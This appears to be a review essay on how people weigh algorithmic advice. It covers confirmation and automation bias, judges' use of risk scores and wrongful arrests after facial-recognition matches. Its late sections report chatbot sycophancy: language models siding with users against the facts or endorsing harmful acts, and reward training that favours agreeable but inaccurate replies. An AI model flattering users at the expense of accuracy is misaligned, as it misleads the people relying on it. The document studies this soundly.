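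This overlap matters for Kempt and Nagel's proposal to let AI provide a physician's second opinion and take no further action when it agrees with the first. In *AI and XAI Second Opinion*, Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues warn of false confirmation. In the melanoma data, agreement was good evidence, since the clinician was right in 85% of the cases where the AI agreed. But a rule that sends only disagreements to another person would have missed 150 of the clinicians' 509 original errors.

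### Confidence after agreement

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues measured how advice that agreed with or contradicted 81 laypeople changed their confidence. The design has an advantage over the medical studies because chance decided whether the advice agreed with the participant. In the medical studies, agreement depended on the case and may have been more common on easy cases.

Each participant read eight short descriptions of symptoms, chose among three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard a scripted recommendation from a supposed AI, which confirmed their choice in four cases and contradicted it in the other four, before answering again. When contradicted, they changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases. Their confidence rose by 0.96 points after confirmation but fell by only 0.09 after contradiction. They took about 2.6 seconds to make a final choice after confirmation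 and 4.7 after contradiction. Whether the voice sounded human or mechanical made no measurable difference.

The researchers accept that automation bias alone could explain the changes of diagnosis. They argue that the confidence ratings also show confirmation bias, because someone who only deferred to the AI would adjust their confidence by similar amounts in both directions. But they overlook that people who switch are then rating a different answer. In the earlier example of a doctor who is right 70% of the time and an independent system that is right 80% of the time, agreement should raise her confidence to 90%. Disagreement should make her switch, with 63% confidence in the new answer. Her confidence would therefore rise 20 points after agreement and fall 7 after disagreement, even without bias.

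The participants who kept their diagnosis after a contradiction are more revealing. A doctor who is 90% sure should become 97% sure if the same system agrees and 69% sure if it disagrees. She is right to keep her answer, but the contradiction should lower her confidence more than agreement would have raised it. In the experiment, confidence fell by only 0.36 points among those who kept their diagnosis, much less than the 0.96 points gained after confirmation. Confirmation bias would produce this pattern, but the evidence is not conclusive, because the people who kept their diagnosis may have been those who trusted the AI least, and because confidence was rated on a seven-point scale rather than as a probability.

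Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite an earlier experiment, on advice from people, that is harder to explain as sound inference. Participants could revise a bet on their own judgment after seeing a partner's. They took into account how strongly the partner agreed with them but not how strongly the partner disagreed. A rational person would worry more about a strong objection than a weak one.

### Pathologists estimating tumour cells

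When answers are percentages, researchers can test whether people give more weight to advice close to their own estimate. Rosbach and colleagues tested this with 25 pathologists, two residents and one other member of pathology staff. The participants, most of whom had at least 15 years of experience, estimated the percentage of cells in a tissue image that were tumour cells. This figure matters because genetic tests need a minimum amount of tumour DNA, and an overestimate can lead a laboratory to trust a negative result from a sample that contained too little.

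Each participant judged 20 images alone and judged them again at least two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen. The AI estimates came from a real model, which was highly accurate on about half the images and made large errors on others. For half the images in each round, participants worked against a ten-second countdown, and the image blurred after 7.5 seconds. This produced 560 pairs of first and final estimates.

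The researchers were looking for false confirmation, so their first test used only 216 of the pairs. In these, the final estimate was more than five percentage points from the truth, and the first estimate, the AI's figure and the final estimate were all wrong in the same direction. The closer the AI's figure was to the participant's first estimate, the closer the final estimate was to the AI's figure (slope 0.61). The researchers took this as a sign of confirmation bias.

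### How a constant weight imitates confirmation bias

A person who treats all advice alike would produce the same pattern. Call her first estimate B, the AI's estimate P, her final estimate F and her weight on advice w. If the weight is constant, then:

F = (1 − w)B + wP

Subtracting P from both sides gives the distance that remains between her final estimate and the advice:

F − P = (1 − w)(B − P)

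If a pathologist gives the AI's advice a fixed weight, the distance remaining between her answer and the AI's is a fixed share of the original distance. With a weight of 0.4, she ends 6 points from the AI if she starts 10 points away, and 18 points away if she starts 30 points away. She ends closer to advice that was already close to her view, even though she gives all advice the same weight. If she ignored the AI, the slope of final distance against original distance would be steepest, because all of the original distance would remain.

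The sign of the reported slope is also inconsistent with the formula. Rosbach and colleagues describe a regression of F − P on P − B. Because P − B is the negative of B − P, a constant weight should give a slope of −(1 − w), which is negative for any weight below 1. A slope of +0.61 would mean that participants typically went past the AI's figure, which does not fit their average weight of about one half. Most likely, one of the two differences was reversed in the calculation. In that case, the slope implies a weight of 0.39, which is ordinary for advice-taking.

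The pattern also appears in accurate estimates. In a supplementary analysis, the researchers found a slope of 0.52 among the 203 final estimates that were within five points of the truth. A constant weight would produce the pattern in these estimates too.

The same reasoning applies to the result on time pressure. The slope was 0.65 without the countdown and 0.56 with it, and the researchers concluded that time pressure weakened confirmation bias. But the slope is one minus the weight, so any increase in reliance lowers it. The researchers measured such an increase directly, with the average weight rising from 0.49 to 0.55 under time pressure. The lower slope may therefore just reflect that increase. The drop in slope is also less certain than the rise in weight, because a difference of 0.09 between slopes could be due to chance here.

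### Separating near advice from distant advice

A constant weight could explain the first result, so Rosbach and colleagues ran a second test. They divided cases by whether the AI's figure was within 15 points of the participant's first estimate, and calculated how much each figure contributed to the final estimate. If people used a constant weight, the contributions should be the same in both groups. The standard errors in brackets indicate how far chance might typically shift each value.

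| Distance between AI and first estimate | Cases | Weight on own estimate | Weight on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points or less | 78 | 0.25 (0.15) | 0.60 (0.17) |
| More than 15 points | 139 | 0.47 (0.05) | 0.43 (0.06) |

The AI had more influence than the participant's own estimate when the two were close, and slightly less when they were far apart, which is consistent with confirmation bias. This is the right kind of test, but the sample is too small to be conclusive. The AI's weight differs by 0.17 between the groups, with a standard error of about 0.18, so a gap this large could easily arise by chance. The figures for near advice are especially imprecise, because when the two estimates are almost the same it is hard to tell which one a person followed.

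Another problem is that the researchers included in both groups only final estimates that were more than five points from the truth. Suppose the true figure is 40%, a pathologist first says 70%, and the AI correctly says 40%. If she gives the advice a weight of 0.9, she ends at 43% and drops out of the analysis because she is within five points of the truth. If she gives it a weight of 0.5, she ends at 55% and stays in. Removing the people who made most use of distant advice lowers the average weight on it.

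This does not happen with near advice, because the researchers kept only cases in which the AI erred in the same direction as the pathologist. If the truth is 40%, the pathologist says 55% and the AI says 60%, any weight from 0 to 1 leaves her between 55% and 60%, so she stays in the analysis. This selection could therefore produce part of the difference even if everyone used a constant weight.

The researchers also calculated a weight for each case with the absolute-value formula described earlier. It averaged 0.55 for near advice and 0.49 for distant advice. But people rarely give the same estimate twice, and this affects the formula most when the advice is near. Suppose a pathologist estimates 40% at first and, ignoring the AI, 46% two weeks later. The formula gives a weight of 6 / (6 + 4), or 0.6, if the AI's figure was 50%, but only 6 / (6 + 34), or 0.15, if it was 80%. A group that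 repeated the task without advice would have shown how much estimates change by chance.

Participants were more confident when the advice was near, averaging 3.87 out of 5, compared with 3.24 when it was not. However, they gave these ratings after seeing the advice, and they may already have been more confident about those images beforehand. People and AI systems tend to agree more on images that are easy to judge. The study is therefore compatible with confirmation bias among pathologists but does not establish it.

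### When the system checks a person's own work

In these experiments, the person and the system judged the same case. In some jobs, the system checks the person's work, and it can reassure the person that a mistake is correct. *Exploring Trust and Performance in Human-Automation Interaction* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical pharmacist who should fill a bottle with drug X but puts in drug Z. A camera system scans the bottle and misidentifies the contents. If it reads them as drug Y, it warns her, giving her a chance to notice her mistake. If it reads them as drug X, it shows a green light, which the researchers call incorrect reassurance.

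They tested the idea on 35 students with a task that had the same structure. A student saw a three-dimensional object and chose which of five pictures they thought showed it from another angle. An AI system then tried to identify the object in the chosen picture, and the student decided whether the choice had been right. Each student did this 60 times and learned the correct answer after every attempt.

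When students had chosen the wrong picture and the AI named a third object, their final answers were right 62.7% of the time. When the AI instead mistook the picture they had chosen for the right object, their final answers were right only 24.2% of the time. They also decided faster after this false reassurance, in 3.3 seconds compared with 4.8.

The gap shows how strongly the students relied on the system, but it does not separate the two biases, because a student who followed every signal would have got all the first kind right and all the second kind wrong. The students showed a slight sign of preferring good news. Among these wrong first choices, they went along with about 76% of the reassurances and 63% of the warnings, but this may be because they were surer of their choices in the reassured cases.

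Accepting reassurance was also usually sensible. The system showed a match for 80% of right choices and 10% of wrong ones, so a student who chose correctly half the time had an 89% chance of being right when it showed a match. Relying on a signal that is usually correct still leads to some false reassurance, which is serious in a pharmacy because the patient may receive the wrong drug.

Students' trust fell by an average of 7.0 points after the AI incorrectly reassured them and 0.8 points after it gave a warning based on the wrong label. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result. The difference may also be reasonable, because a warning based on the wrong label still correctly alerts a person to her mistake. A pharmacist who never learned that the label was wrong would have no reason to trust the AI less.

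### Conditions that favour each bias

An unsure person may give up her answer when a system contradicts her and stop looking for evidence when it agrees, so wrong advice can do harm in both ways within one set of cases. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a pilot study of lung cancer detection, radiologists working without AI wrongly called eight chest X-rays abnormal in 51.4% of readings. When an AI wrongly labelled those X-rays abnormal, the share rose to between 80.5% and 86.0%, depending on how the study presented the AI's results. In about half the readings, the AI repeated an error that radiologists would have made anyway, and it led them into error in roughly 60% to 70% of the rest. These figures are very uncertain because they come from only eight images.

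Forming an opinion first only partly protects people from automation bias. *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* reports on general practitioners who diagnosed skin lesions before and after seeing fictitious AI advice. When the advice was wrong, the share of correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points, while the doctors' confidence rose by 5.7 points. Kokje, in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, found that delaying advice, or showing it only in some cases, reduced over-reliance when people compared two faces, but also led them to disregard correct advice more often.

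People appear to rely more on the system's answer when they have less time. Pathologists gave the AI more weight on average under the countdown. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite another experiment in which people with 25 seconds to decide rejected wrong AI predictions more often than people with 10 seconds. In both cases, people with less time had less opportunity to form or check their own view. Some added reliance is reasonable then, since a hurried estimate is usually poorer.

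Selten and colleagues point out that automation bias occurs mainly in fields that have long used highly reliable systems, whereas the officers in their study saw a new system in only a few written scenarios. Short experiments may therefore underestimate how much people defer to a system once they have stopped checking it. They may also miss the effects of strong prior views, such as stereotypes about the people being judged.

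Skill has a less certain effect. In the melanoma study, the least accurate quarter of clinicians reduced their errors from 145 to 99 with AI advice, while the 15 most accurate increased theirs from 26 to 38. This increase may not mean that AI advice harms good clinicians, because Wies and colleagues chose both groups by their first-round scores, when each clinician judged only about 14 lesions. Some of the best had been lucky and some of the worst unlucky, so the two groups would probably have moved closer together in a second round even without advice.

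## How the user's aims shape what is asked and what is accepted

The people in these experiments had little to gain from one answer over another, but people who use algorithms at work often have something to gain. A doctor whose clinic is running late may hope for a low cancer score because a referral means more paperwork, and a detective with few leads may hope that facial-recognition software will return a match.

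Such aims affect what a person asks and whether she acts on the result, checks it or ignores it. They can also lead her, after she has decided, to cite the output as justification for what she would have done anyway. The algorithm did not influence her decision in that case, but colleagues who read her notes will think it did and may be slower to question her.

### Wanting an answer and expecting it

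Motivated reasoning occurs when a person's wish for a conclusion affects how she looks for evidence and judges it. Wanting a conclusion is different from expecting it. For example, a doctor who believes her patient is depressed expects a low cancer score, while a doctor who is behind schedule wants one regardless of what she believes about the patient.

The difference matters because a well-founded expectation is a good reason to doubt an output that contradicts it, whereas a late-running clinic is no evidence about the patient. Expecting an answer and wanting it are hard to separate in practice because people often expect what they want. To separate them, a researcher would have to change what participants stand to gain without changing their beliefs, for instance by paying half of them if one answer is right. The experiments on algorithmic advice described below did not do this, so they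 can show that people favour some outputs but not why.

A user's hopes can distort the outcome even if every step they take is sound. Suppose the cancer calculator assesses several hundred patients and makes ten errors, five false alarms and five missed cancers. A doctor who hopes to avoid referrals rechecks every alert, catches all five false alarms, and accepts every all-clear. She has halved the number of errors, and a colleague reviewing her checks would find nothing wrong with them. But all five remaining errors are missed cancers, because she checked only the results she hoped were wrong.

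### Following advice that fits a stereotype

Selective adherence means following an algorithm's advice only when it fits one's views or stereotypes. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc's *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that tested for it.

In the first experiment, 605 people saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm and others believed it came from a human expert. They followed the algorithm no more than the expert, which the researchers took as a lack of automation bias. The second experiment, with 904 people, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants followed a prediction of poor performance more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This selective adherence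 did not differ significantly between advice from an algorithm and advice from a person.

In their third experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. They ran it shortly after a national scandal in which the Dutch tax authority, relying partly on a discriminatory algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination, which is plausible, but they could not test it. The civil servants may have differed from the earlier participants in other ways or guessed the study's purpose, and the earlier result may have been partly due to chance.

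An American experiment found a similar pattern with race. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen asked 1,156 online workers to predict how likely criminal defendants were to be arrested again or miss a court date if released before trial. Each worker read 40 short profiles that included the defendant's race and, for each, chose a figure from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. Most workers also saw a risk score from a statistical model that did not use race.

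The researchers measured the score's influence as a weight on advice. For workers who saw the score from the start, they used a control group's average prediction in place of a first judgment. When the score was higher than that average, its weight was 0.50 for black defendants and 0.12 for white ones. If the control group put a defendant's risk at 30% and the score was 50%, these weights would give an average prediction of 40% for a black defendant and about 32% for a white one. When the score was lower than the control average, it lowered predictions more for white defendants, but this difference was smaller and mostly not statistically reliable.

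This measure becomes unstable when the score is close to the control average. If the two are five points apart, a single ten-point step on the response scale changes the influence by 2. Green and Chen also used a simpler measure, the average distance between people's predictions and the score. Relative to the score, predictions by workers who saw the plain score were 2.3 percentage points higher for black defendants than for white ones. A gap of that size would change few individual decisions, but it worked against black defendants in every version of the experiment.

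The workers had no obvious wish for any defendant to be dangerous, so expectation is the more likely cause. A few said they had considered race because they thought it would improve their predictions. In the sample, 40% of black defendants and 21% of white defendants had broken the terms of their release. But black defendants also had more previous arrests, which the model's estimates already reflected, so a worker who raised her estimate because of race may have counted the same information twice. Workers were paid for accuracy, but moving a prediction ten points away from a defendant's true risk cost them an average of a twentieth of a cent, too little to discourage such adjustments.

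When workers made their own prediction before seeing the score, the racial gap in the score's influence fell from 0.38 to 0.07. These figures are not fully comparable, because the second is calculated from each worker's own first prediction instead of the control average, but the gap on a simpler measure also fell, from 2.3 points to 0.6. Telling workers the outcome after each case widened the gap to 4.1 points. Many of these workers had begun to answer 0% or 100%, and more extreme answers may have magnified whatever leanings they had.

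### Judges and risk scores

Field studies reviewed by Green and Chen found that professionals in courts also follow scores unevenly. In Kentucky and Virginia, judges often overrode the risk assessment when it recommended release, and they relied on it less over time, so the assessments did not produce a large and lasting rise in the number of people released. Researchers found similar results in Cook County, Illinois, and in two California counties.

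A judge can override a model's recommendation without being biased. She meets the defendant and hears facts that the model does not use, such as a threat to a witness. She may also think that the programme's designers set the bar for release too low. But she has a personal reason to be wary of releasing people, because she can be publicly criticised if a defendant she releases commits a crime, whereas if she detains someone who would not have committed one, nobody can show that she was wrong.

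The evidence on race is harder to explain by private information. In Broward County, Florida, judges treated black defendants more harshly than white ones for crossing into a higher risk category. Defendants just above and just below a category boundary have almost the same score, so their labels differ much more than their risk does. Judges are therefore probably giving the label more weight when it fits what they already think. In Kentucky, the use of a risk assessment increased racial disparities in pretrial decisions.

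A judge can also use a score to justify a decision she has already made. If she intends to detain someone, she can cite the score if it is high and omit it if it is low, so an observer who read only the cases in which she cited a score would overestimate how much she relied on it. Green and Chen cite earlier work suggesting that automated systems create a "moral buffer", which makes people feel less responsible for what they do. If so, a score could make a harsh decision easier even for a judge who had made up her mind before seeing it.

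### A face match treated as an identification

Facial-recognition software compares a face in a photograph or video with a database, such as driver's licence photographs, and returns the most similar faces as possible matches. Several American police forces have treated a possible match as the culprit.

In April and May 2025, someone used a fake US Army identity card to take thousands of dollars from banks in North Dakota, according to FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case*. Police in Fargo had surveillance footage of the suspect. Townhall reports that another agency's system flagged Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee, and that a judge signed a warrant for her arrest on 1 July. Detectives had compared the footage with her licence photograph and found the resemblance strong enough to seek charges, according to IBTimes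 UK's *Facial Recognition Error Wrongfully Jails Tennessee Grandmother for Six Months*.

Police arrested Lipps later that month. She spent almost four months in a Tennessee jail as a fugitive, although she says she had never been on an aeroplane or to North Dakota, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026). Officers took her to North Dakota at the end of October. Gall reports in *Innocent grandmother spends more than 5 months in jail for AI error* (2026) that her lawyer then found bank records showing that she was buying things in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. Fargo's police chief later acknowledged that his department had made "a few" errors.

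Investigators could have found most of this out before the arrest. Nathan Wessler, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), told A&E that the police had the perpetrator's fingerprints and DNA, and could also have checked Lipps's alibi or sought a warrant for her phone's location. Lipps has sued the city and a detective for $10 million, alleging that the police treated the match as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, without corroborating evidence (McConvey, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, 2026).

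The detectives compared the two faces, but this was a weak check. The software had picked Lipps from a huge number of people because she looked like the suspect, so a second look was likely to find a resemblance whether or not she was guilty. Suppose a database holds five million photographs and the software wrongly matches one innocent person in a million. A search will then return about five innocent people who all look like the suspect. If the culprit is also in the database, each of the six matches has a one in six chance of being the right person. If not, all the matches are innocent. Telling them apart requires evidence unrelated to appearance, such as a fingerprint or a bank record.

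A witness who picks the candidate out of a set of photographs adds little evidence, for the same reason. INCLO's *Facial recognition technology keeps making the same mistakes* reports, citing an ACLU account, that police had put at least seven of the people they wrongly arrested into photo line-ups because the software had flagged them. The witness may have made the same mistake as the software, but a detective could easily take the witness's choice as independent evidence.

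### What investigators left unchecked

The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026), published in June, reports that 15 people are known to have been wrongfully arrested in the United States after a facial recognition match, up from 14 in the organisation's April count. In January 2025 the *Washington Post* had found at least eight and reported that police had not verified alibis or other evidence, according to OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025). Some of the cases are old, so the rise does not mean that the mistake has become twice as common. The true number is probably higher, since few rules require police to disclose that they used the software. No one knows how many correct arrests began with a match, so the count cannot be used to calculate an error rate.

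In one of the older cases, Kimberlee Williams spent six months in jail after a facial-recognition system misidentified her. An investigator at a bank had run security footage through the system and sent her name to police in Maryland, who obtained warrants. INCLO reports that nobody checked whether she could have been at the scene. According to the ACLU of Maryland, prosecutors in one county dropped their case in October 2021, but she still faced charges in two others based on the same misidentification. The three counties' accusations all depended on one search, so they were not independent evidence of her guilt.

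The fifteenth person on the ACLU's list, Robert Dillon, told police that he had been more than 300 miles away when a man tried to lure a child from a McDonald's in Florida. Police used the facial recognition match as the key evidence against his alibi, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. The ACLU, which represents him, says that when police applied for a warrant, they also concealed evidence that he could not have committed the crime. If that is true, too much trust in the software cannot fully explain the arrest, because someone who simply believed the match would have no reason to hide anything. In Lipps's case, by contrast, nothing public shows whether the Fargo detectives wanted her to be guilty or just thought that she was.

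Most of the people on the list are black, although Dillon is white. This could be because the software makes more errors on black faces, because police run more searches on black suspects, or because police accept a match more readily when it fits a stereotype. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* notes that most algorithms have shown bias in government tests, but that the top-ranked ones now show very little difference between groups. A list of arrests does not show which of these explanations are correct, so it is not good evidence of selective adherence by police.

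A rule that a match is only a lead may not be enough either. Alain Vizcay Osorio was jailed in Kentucky on suspicion of cheque fraud until he showed that he had not been at the bank. According to his complaint, the local police department's policy barred officers from establishing identity by facial recognition alone. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused to dismiss his lawsuit against the detective in November 2026, and ruled that the constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The case has not yet gone to trial.

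### The order of a list of candidates

When software returns several candidates, an examiner usually sees them in order of similarity. In *The Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (2012), Itiel Dror and colleagues tested whether this order affects fingerprint experts. They added 3,680 computer-generated lists of 15 candidates each to the normal casework of 23 fingerprint examiners and varied the position of the matching print.

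The match's position on the list affected how often examiners missed it, either by ruling it out or by calling the comparison inconclusive. When examiners identified the wrong print, they were more likely to choose one near the top, even when the correct print was further down. Because the lists arrived as ordinary work, the examiners had no reason to be more careful than usual.

These errors probably came from expectation. A search system that works well puts the right print first most of the time, so an examiner has good reason to look there first and expect a match. But the ranking is based on similarity, which the examiner is about to judge for herself. If she lets the rank decide a doubtful comparison, she counts the similarity twice. She may also stop looking once she finds a convincing print. A detective who sees a plausible face at the top of a list is in the same position, but has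 less training in comparison and perhaps a stronger wish for a result.

### Questions that carry their answer

A person can build her expectation into the question she asks a chatbot. If a doctor asks "could this be depression?" about a tired patient who has lost weight, the chatbot may reply that both symptoms are common in depression. That is true, but it doesn't help her choose between depression and cancer. If 60% of depressed patients and 60% of cancer patients like hers had these symptoms, the symptoms wouldn't change the odds between the two diseases. So a leading question can mislead her even if the chatbot makes no mistake. If she asked what would distinguish the two diseases, she would be more likely to learn which test to order.

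She can also reveal her opinion to a chatbot, for example by writing that she is fairly sure it is depression. A risk calculator works from the symptoms and test results, so her opinion can affect its output only through what she enters. A chatbot can respond to the opinion itself, which is a problem if it is sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy.

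In the earlier example, a doctor's chance of being right rose from 70% to about 90% when an independent system that is right 80% of the time agreed with her. Suppose she now tells a chatbot her diagnosis, and it agrees with 95% of her right answers and 60% of her wrong ones. In 1,000 cases, it agrees with 665 right answers and 180 wrong ones, so she is right only 79% of the time when it agrees. When it disagrees, she is right in only 35 of 155 cases, or about 23%. She should therefore give little weight to support from such an agreeable chatbot and take its objections very seriously, but someone who wants to be right is likely to do the reverse.

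A person can also rephrase a question until she likes the answer. If a chatbot gave false reassurance one time in five, someone who asked up to three times and stopped when reassured would get false reassurance 49% of the time. This assumes that each reply is independent. Real replies to similar questions tend to resemble each other, so the figure would usually be lower, but still above 20%.

### Chatbots that take the user's side

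Sycophancy is easiest to measure on factual questions, where researchers can check whether a chatbot abandons a correct answer to please the user. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied personal advice, where there is often no agreed answer. They point out that a chatbot can please a user by disagreeing with her. A user who writes that she thinks she did something wrong may hope to hear that she did not.

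The researchers gave three sets of messages to 11 language models and counted how often the models endorsed what the user had done. The first set contained general requests for advice. Human advisers had endorsed the user's action in 39% of their clear answers to these requests, and the models did so much more often. The second set contained 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and other members vote on who was at fault. The vote had gone against the writer in all of these posts, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of them. The third set contained 6,560 statements about harmful or irresponsible acts, such as deceiving someone, and the models endorsed 47% of them.

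These percentages need careful interpretation. The human endorsement rate for the forum posts was zero because the researchers selected posts with that result, and a single person who had not seen the vote would also have sided with some of the writers. The rates also leave out replies that neither endorsed nor rejected the action. For the harmful acts, a typical model gave a clear verdict on only about 1,430 of the 6,560 statements, so it explicitly endorsed roughly one in ten of all the statements. The researchers tested models available in 2025, which developers have since replaced.

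Two experiments then examined the effect on people. In one, 804 participants read a dispute from the forum in which the vote had gone against the writer, and imagined themselves in the writer's place. They then read an AI reply that either supported the writer or sided with the vote. On a seven-point scale, those who read the supportive reply rated themselves about two points higher on being in the right. Their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship was about one and a half points lower.

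In the other experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed one version to be sycophantic, and they checked that it endorsed users about as often as commercial models did. The effects were smaller but in the same direction. People who had talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to make amends. Its replies also mentioned the other person less often, which may partly explain these effects.

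In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. This may be partly because they took agreement as a sign of quality, as described earlier. But the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, in which people would have had weaker expectations about who was right but would still have wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The results therefore look more like motivated reasoning than most of the evidence on algorithmic advice does.

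The experiments compared a supportive model with a less supportive one. In the experiment with written disputes, some of the gap must have come from critical replies that made people doubt themselves, but the experiment cannot show how much because it had no group that received no advice. The experiments also do not show that the sycophantic advice was wrong in any particular case, because only one side of each real conflict described it. Cheng and colleagues measured people's intentions immediately afterwards, and some of those who felt vindicated may have apologised the next day.

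### How ratings can reward agreement

The preference for agreeable replies matters for training as well. Developers commonly ask people to compare two replies to the same message and then train a reward model, a second program that gives higher scores to the kinds of reply that people prefer. They adjust the chatbot until it produces replies with high scores. In the usual version, if replies A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is:

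P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose that raters prefer an accurate reply to an inaccurate one 60% of the time when both agree with them equally (odds of 1.5 to 1), and prefer a reply that agrees with them 65% of the time when both are equally accurate (odds of about 1.86 to 1). If accuracy and agreement add separately to a reply's score, raters will choose an inaccurate reply that agrees with them over an accurate one that disagrees at odds of 1.86 / 1.5, or 1.24 to 1, which is about 55% of the time. A developer who trains a chatbot on these ratings will push it towards the inaccurate reply, even though the raters care about accuracy.

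Which reply is rated higher depends on who rates it. An expert who can check the facts may prefer the accurate reply 90% of the time. Ordinary users often cannot check the facts, and on personal matters they are judging advice about themselves.

OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users complained that the new version flattered them and praised bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew it within days of releasing it. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

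Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed before the release that the model's behaviour seemed slightly off. The company released it anyway because its standard evaluations looked good and the users who tried it appeared to like it. None of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy, and the user trial was unlikely to reveal it, since people who enjoy agreement will rate an overly agreeable model well. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers also have little commercial reason to remove a quality that brings users back.

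### Reasoning with a chatbot

Chatbots do not necessarily make people's confirmation bias worse. Hinduja, Ebel and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation Bias in Human-AI Interactions*, tested this with an experimental survey in which people judged pieces of information that did or did not fit their beliefs. Participants showed strong confirmation bias in their overall beliefs, but neither working with an AI nor receiving guidance on how to write prompts significantly changed it. The AI was better than groups of people at picking out credible information, so it could have corrected the participants, but they apparently did not make enough use of it. These results are preliminary, and the researchers could have missed a small effect.

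In *Exploring the Effects of User Trust in Generative AI on Decision-Making*, Kamada, Takahashi and colleagues asked twelve students in Japan to decide whether to approve ten loan applications, first alone and then after consulting ChatGPT in their own words. The researchers report that using ChatGPT often triggered confirmation bias, which could lower the quality of decisions. But accuracy barely changed. Students were right 54.2% of the time alone and 53.3% of the time with ChatGPT, a difference of one decision out of 120.

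The task could hardly have shown a larger effect. ChatGPT was right on 49.2% of the applications, no better than chance, so its agreement with a student was no evidence that the student was right, and its advice could have helped only by luck. A student who copied every answer would have lost only about five percentage points on average.

A few students did better with ChatGPT than they or ChatGPT did alone. They had often used it at the start, for example to ask for background on how lenders assess applications, before asking about the decision. Kamada and colleagues suggest that this may reduce confirmation bias. Each student had only ten questions, so some would have done better by chance, but the idea is reasonable. A person who asks for background before she has a view to defend has less opportunity to put the answer she wants into the question.

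## How the wording and order of a result change its influence

The wording of a system's answer, and when it appears, can change what a person does with it. A doctor's cancer calculator, for example, could come with a note that it is right about 80% of patients or that it is wrong about 20%. It could show "refer this patient" or "raised risk of cancer", and it could give the patient's chance of having cancer or of not having it. The doctor could see this figure before or after examining the patient.

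If the doctor reacted differently to the two accuracy notes, or to the two ways of stating the risk, that would be a framing effect. The other two changes alter more than the wording. "Refer this patient" adds a judgment about how much risk justifies a referral, and seeing the figure early can affect what she looks for during the examination.

### Eighty per cent correct or twenty per cent wrong

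Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked 175 university students to play clinicians and sort images of tissue made up of dark and light cells. The majority colour determined whether a sample was positive or negative for a fictitious disease. An AI system labelled the first 60 samples. It was right on 50 of them and wrong on all ten in which 40% of the cells were dark and 60% light. The students then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

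Before starting, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy. The table gives their errors on the kind of sample that the AI always got wrong.

| What students read | Errors with the AI on | Errors after the AI was off |
|---|---|---|
| "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| Nothing | 29% | 19% |

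The only statistically reliable difference between the groups was in the second half of the AI-assisted samples, where students who had read "20% wrong" made fewer errors than those who had read nothing. The difference between the two wordings was not significant. Students varied so much that the seven-point gap between 13% and 20% has a standard error of about six points, so the true effect could be a large advantage for "20% wrong" or a small advantage for "80% correct".

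Vicente and Matute recommend stating the error rate because "20% wrong" improved significantly on giving no rate, while "80% correct" did not. This does not show that the two wordings differ from each other in effect. Their data support the weaker conclusion that telling people how often a system errs, in one form or another, probably makes them more careful.

The wording did not work by making the AI seem less accurate. When asked afterwards how often it had been wrong, students who had read "20% wrong" guessed 27% on average, those who had read "80% correct" guessed 35%, and those who had read neither guessed 22%. The real figure was 17%, so the last group guessed most accurately, yet they copied the AI's errors most. They knew roughly how often it failed but did not apply this to the samples in front of them.

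Earlier experiments on the two wordings had conflicting results. According to Vicente and Matute, Lacson and colleagues (2005) found that people searching for a letter among other letters used an automated aid differently depending on whether it was described as "80% correct" or "20% incorrect". Kim and Song (2020, 2023) used a desert survival puzzle and found no difference between an AI with "80% accuracy" and one with "a 20% error rate". People who read either figure trusted the AI less and accepted its suggestions less often than people who had no figure. This fits the table, where people who were told nothing made the most errors.

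Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, found that telling people an automated driving system's chance of failure instead of its chance of success had no significant effect on their trust, how often they followed its advice or how often they chose correctly. The researchers gave 30 people one of these chances before each simulator drive, in words such as "relatively high" and "relatively low". As the car approached a junction in fog, the system advised braking or driving on, and the person had seven seconds to choose.

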